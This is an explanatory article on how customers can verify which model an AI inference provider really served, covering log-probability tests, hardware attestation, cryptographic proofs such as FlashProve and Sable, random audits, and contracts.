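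This method is very sensitive because every token provides a measurement, but it also picks up differences between honest hosts. When Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two inference engines and two types of GPU, the log probabilities varied, especially for the first few tokens. Hosts that process many customers' requests together add further variation. Cai and colleagues write in one place that log probabilities can reliably reveal quantization, and in another that the method is the strongest one that relies on software alone but still isn't accurate enough. As with benchmark scores, the tester would first have to measure how much genuine copies of the model differ.

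The prompts can be anything, so a provider can't recognise them from a list. But it can withhold log probabilities, which isn't suspicious in itself because providers have other reasons to do so.

A provider that does offer them can return genuine numbers for any test prompts it recognises, but faking the numbers for other prompts is harder. The provider could have the claimed model score the substitute's finished answer. This takes less computing than writing an answer, but it would still use up part of the saving. The scores might also be suspiciously low, because the substitute would sometimes produce words to which the claimed model gives a low probability.

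The provider has an easier way to evade detection, because the tester has to ask for log probabilities and many ordinary customers never do. It could send every request for log probabilities to the claimed model and all other requests to the substitute. A customer who always asked for log probabilities would then always get the model they had paid for.

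## Can a provider prove which model answered?

A provider can prove which model answered in two main ways. Its hardware can sign a statement about the software and model that are running, which slows a well-configured service by a few percent. The provider can also produce a mathematical proof, which doesn't require trusting the hardware but takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as generating the answer.

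A provider can attach either kind of evidence to its answer to any prompt, so it gains nothing by recognising benchmark questions. If a substitute model answers an ordinary prompt, the answer will lack valid evidence and the customer can reject it.

### How attestation works

Attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software, and possibly which model, is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a whole virtual machine this way, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the memory that holds the model. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build such a service:

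1. **Measure the software.** When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the core of the operating system and its start-up files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. A program among the start-up files then checks the rest of the disk, including the software that serves the model.
2. **Measure the model.** The serving software computes a hash of the model's parameters. A smaller model or a 4-bit copy would have a different hash.
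3. **Create a key.** The serving software generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected memory.
4. **Sign the report.** The hardware signs a report of the measurements, using a key that the user can trace back to the manufacturer.
5. **Check the report.** The user verifies the signature, compares the measurements with published values, and confirms that the connection carrying the answers uses the key created in step 3.

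Without the last check, a provider could show a genuine report from one machine while another machine answered. A program can run all of these checks automatically whenever it connects.

The provider has to publish the serving software, because unpublished software could contain its own rule for switching models. The model itself can stay private. Anyone can compute the correct hash of an open-weight model, but outsiders have nothing to compare a proprietary model's hash with, so attestation shows only that the proprietary model's name always refers to the same file.

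Even that would make a public benchmark much more useful. If an evaluator and a customer both see the same hash and the same serving software, the evaluator's score applies to the customer's model. The provider cannot switch to a better model for the test, even if it recognises every question.

### What attestation costs

Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B from one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection:

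| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Protected | Unprotected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15.38% lower |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 2.88% lower |
| Delay before first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16.18% longer |

The 2.88% matters most to a provider, because it charges by the token and usually serves many customers at once. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, which also shrank as the GPU handled more work at once.

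Larger models need several GPUs, which have to encrypt the data they send one another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a 229-billion-parameter model on newer B200 GPUs. With answers of about 2,000 tokens, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%. For a 397-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 1.9% with prompts of about 32,000.

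These results depend on careful configuration. With standard software, a small model on one GPU lost 34% to 39% of its throughput because the protection forced the GPU to wait after each step. With patched software, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less. A provider that tried only the standard version might reasonably conclude that attestation reduces throughput too much to be practical. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They did not measure start-up time or test whether the protection withstands attack.

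Apple already uses attestation on a large scale, though to protect privacy. Under its Private Cloud Compute system, announced in 2024, an Apple device sends an AI request only to servers that can show they are running publicly listed software.

### What attestation can miss

A reseller can forward prompts to an unprotected machine, so attestation helps the reseller's customers only if their own software encrypts each prompt for the protected machine, or if the reseller's software also runs in protected hardware. A provider could also offer attestation to customers who ask for it and send everyone else's prompts to a substitute model.

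Developers of proprietary models could protect resellers' customers more simply by digitally signing each answer together with the prompt and the model's name. A reseller couldn't forge the signature, and customers could detect any change it made to the prompt. Customers would have to trust the developer, but the method needs no special hardware. Developers have little reason to sign answers for shadow APIs, which break their terms, but an authorised gateway could pass the signatures on.

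The hash of the parameters also doesn't cover a hidden system prompt or a cut in reasoning effort, so the provider has to include these in the measured software or report them separately. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) that industry and legal experts want every answer to come with a hardware-signed statement of the model, the hash of its parameters, its precision and the hash of its system prompt.

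The hardware can have flaws that a provider could exploit. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. A provider with such a key could sign a false report for an unprotected machine. The attack takes skill and physical access, so a dishonest host is a more realistic threat than an outside hacker.

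Even without flaws, as Cai and colleagues point out, the customer has only moved their trust from the provider to the hardware's manufacturer.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each answer, it writes the model's calculations as a very large set of equations linking the prompt, the parameters, every intermediate value and the answer. The proof combines these equations using random numbers that the provider can't choose, so even one false equation would almost certainly make the check fail. The customer can check the proof without running the model.

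In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that keeps the model's parameters secret. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* presented a system better suited to open-weight models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
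| Computing compared with an ordinary answer | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on a CPU | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

The FlashProve computing and checking times come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Both systems are far faster than earlier ones. The only previous proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

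Proofs are still expensive. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens. DeepSeek's peak price for V4 Pro, a far more capable model, is about $4 per million output tokens.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as a complete one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs reveal some information about the model's parameters, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

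FlashProve and Sable also change the model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding differs slightly between machines, so a provider can't prove the result exactly. Both systems replace the calculation with one that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K. A provider using Sable would therefore have to disclose that it is selling a slightly altered copy of the model.

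*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving the answers of an unmodified service. The proof is meant to cover the model, precision, hidden prompt and reasoning budget without revealing the secret parts. So far, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

At least one company, Attestable, is trying to sell proofs. It launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Its early results were for requests of up to 16,000 tokens. Anthropic called FlashProve "intermediate progress", and Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it.

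### Checking a random sample of answers

A customer can reduce the cost by asking for proof of only a few answers, chosen at random after the provider has sent them. If a share s of all answers came from a substitute, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If the provider used a substitute for 10% of answers, 44 checks would catch it 99% of the time. With Sable, 44 proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about $2.80. As with tests on past requests, the provider can't tell in advance which answers the customer will check. But it has to serve the provable version of the model to everyone and keep a record of the random numbers used, or it can't prove its honest answers later. The customer also has to treat a refusal to prove an answer as a failed check.

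An auditor with a genuine copy of the model can instead recompute the sampled answers. This adds almost no work for the provider, but two genuine copies often give different answers. If the provider records the random numbers it used, the auditor can reuse them, and a genuine copy should then make nearly all the same choices. Some methods also check the model's internal values. With TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, the provider sends hashes of some of these values, and the auditor checks whether they are close enough to its own.

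Other methods let the customer check the internal values with very little computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) added 0.97% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to answer, plus 0.12% for the check. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's internal values, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, whereas a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. However, each check reveals some of the model's parameters and, because it is statistical, gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

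These methods suit open-weight models best, because the developer of a proprietary model would have to give an auditor its parameters or let the auditor work on its premises. Customers of open-weight hosts can also send the same request to several providers and have a referee recompute any step where the providers' results differ. This works if at least one provider is honest (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

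### Letting the customer check the arithmetic

For open-weight models, the customer can also check the provider's calculations as they arrive. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of parameters, M, by a list of numbers, x. To check the provider's result, y, the customer picks a random list r and tests whether

(rM)x = ry.

Suppose M has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). The correct y is (17, 39). If r is (2, 1), then rM is (5, 8), and (rM)x and ry both equal 73. If the provider had returned (17, 40), ry would be 74 and the check would fail. A wrong answer can pass for some values of r, but this is very unlikely if the customer chooses r at random from a large enough range.

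Computing rM afresh each time would take as much work as computing y. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by preparing an encoded version of M in advance, from which the customer needs only a few rows. The customer's computer also does the smaller calculations between the multiplications. A laptop received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU checked 24 to 33, with almost no extra work for the provider. The customer needs a fast connection (1 gigabit per second in the tests). The provider has to send its intermediate results, but a host of a public model has little reason to keep these secret.

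### Contracts and inspections

A customer can also require the provider to say what it runs and let someone check. The contract could name the model's dated version, precision and reasoning effort, list when another model may answer, and require notice before any change. It should also specify a refund for breaking these substitution terms, so that the customer doesn't have to prove how much harm a substitute did.

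Precise wording matters because the law usually treats access to an AI model as a service, which makes warranty rules for goods hard to apply, according to 蕃新聞. The site adds that hiding a substitution deep in the documentation, with a default that works against the user, could count as deceptive under US consumer law. OpenRouter, for example, may use hosts that run quantized models unless the customer opts out.

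A contract is easier to enforce if it gives an outside auditor access to the provider's routing rules and records. The customer could give the auditor a random sample of past requests, and the auditor could look up which model file answered each one. The auditor could also check the routing software for a rule that singles out benchmark questions.

A provider could falsify its records, so the auditor should also compare them with the provider's spending and equipment. A reseller that billed customers for a billion tokens from V4 Pro should have invoices for about a billion tokens from DeepSeek. The 405-billion-parameter Llama at 16 bits needs about 810 GB of memory for the parameters alone, so a host can't be running it on a single server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

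An honest provider may still refuse an inspection because its records contain other customers' data and reveal its costs. A strict contract would also stop it from moving requests to another model when demand is high. The provider may refuse attestation because publishing the serving software would show competitors how it makes its models run fast, and because every software update would need a new published measurement. A large company can make inspection a condition of a big contract, but an individual customer can't. One auditor could certify a provider on behalf of all its customers, as financial auditors do for shareholders, though an anonymous reseller would be unlikely to agree.
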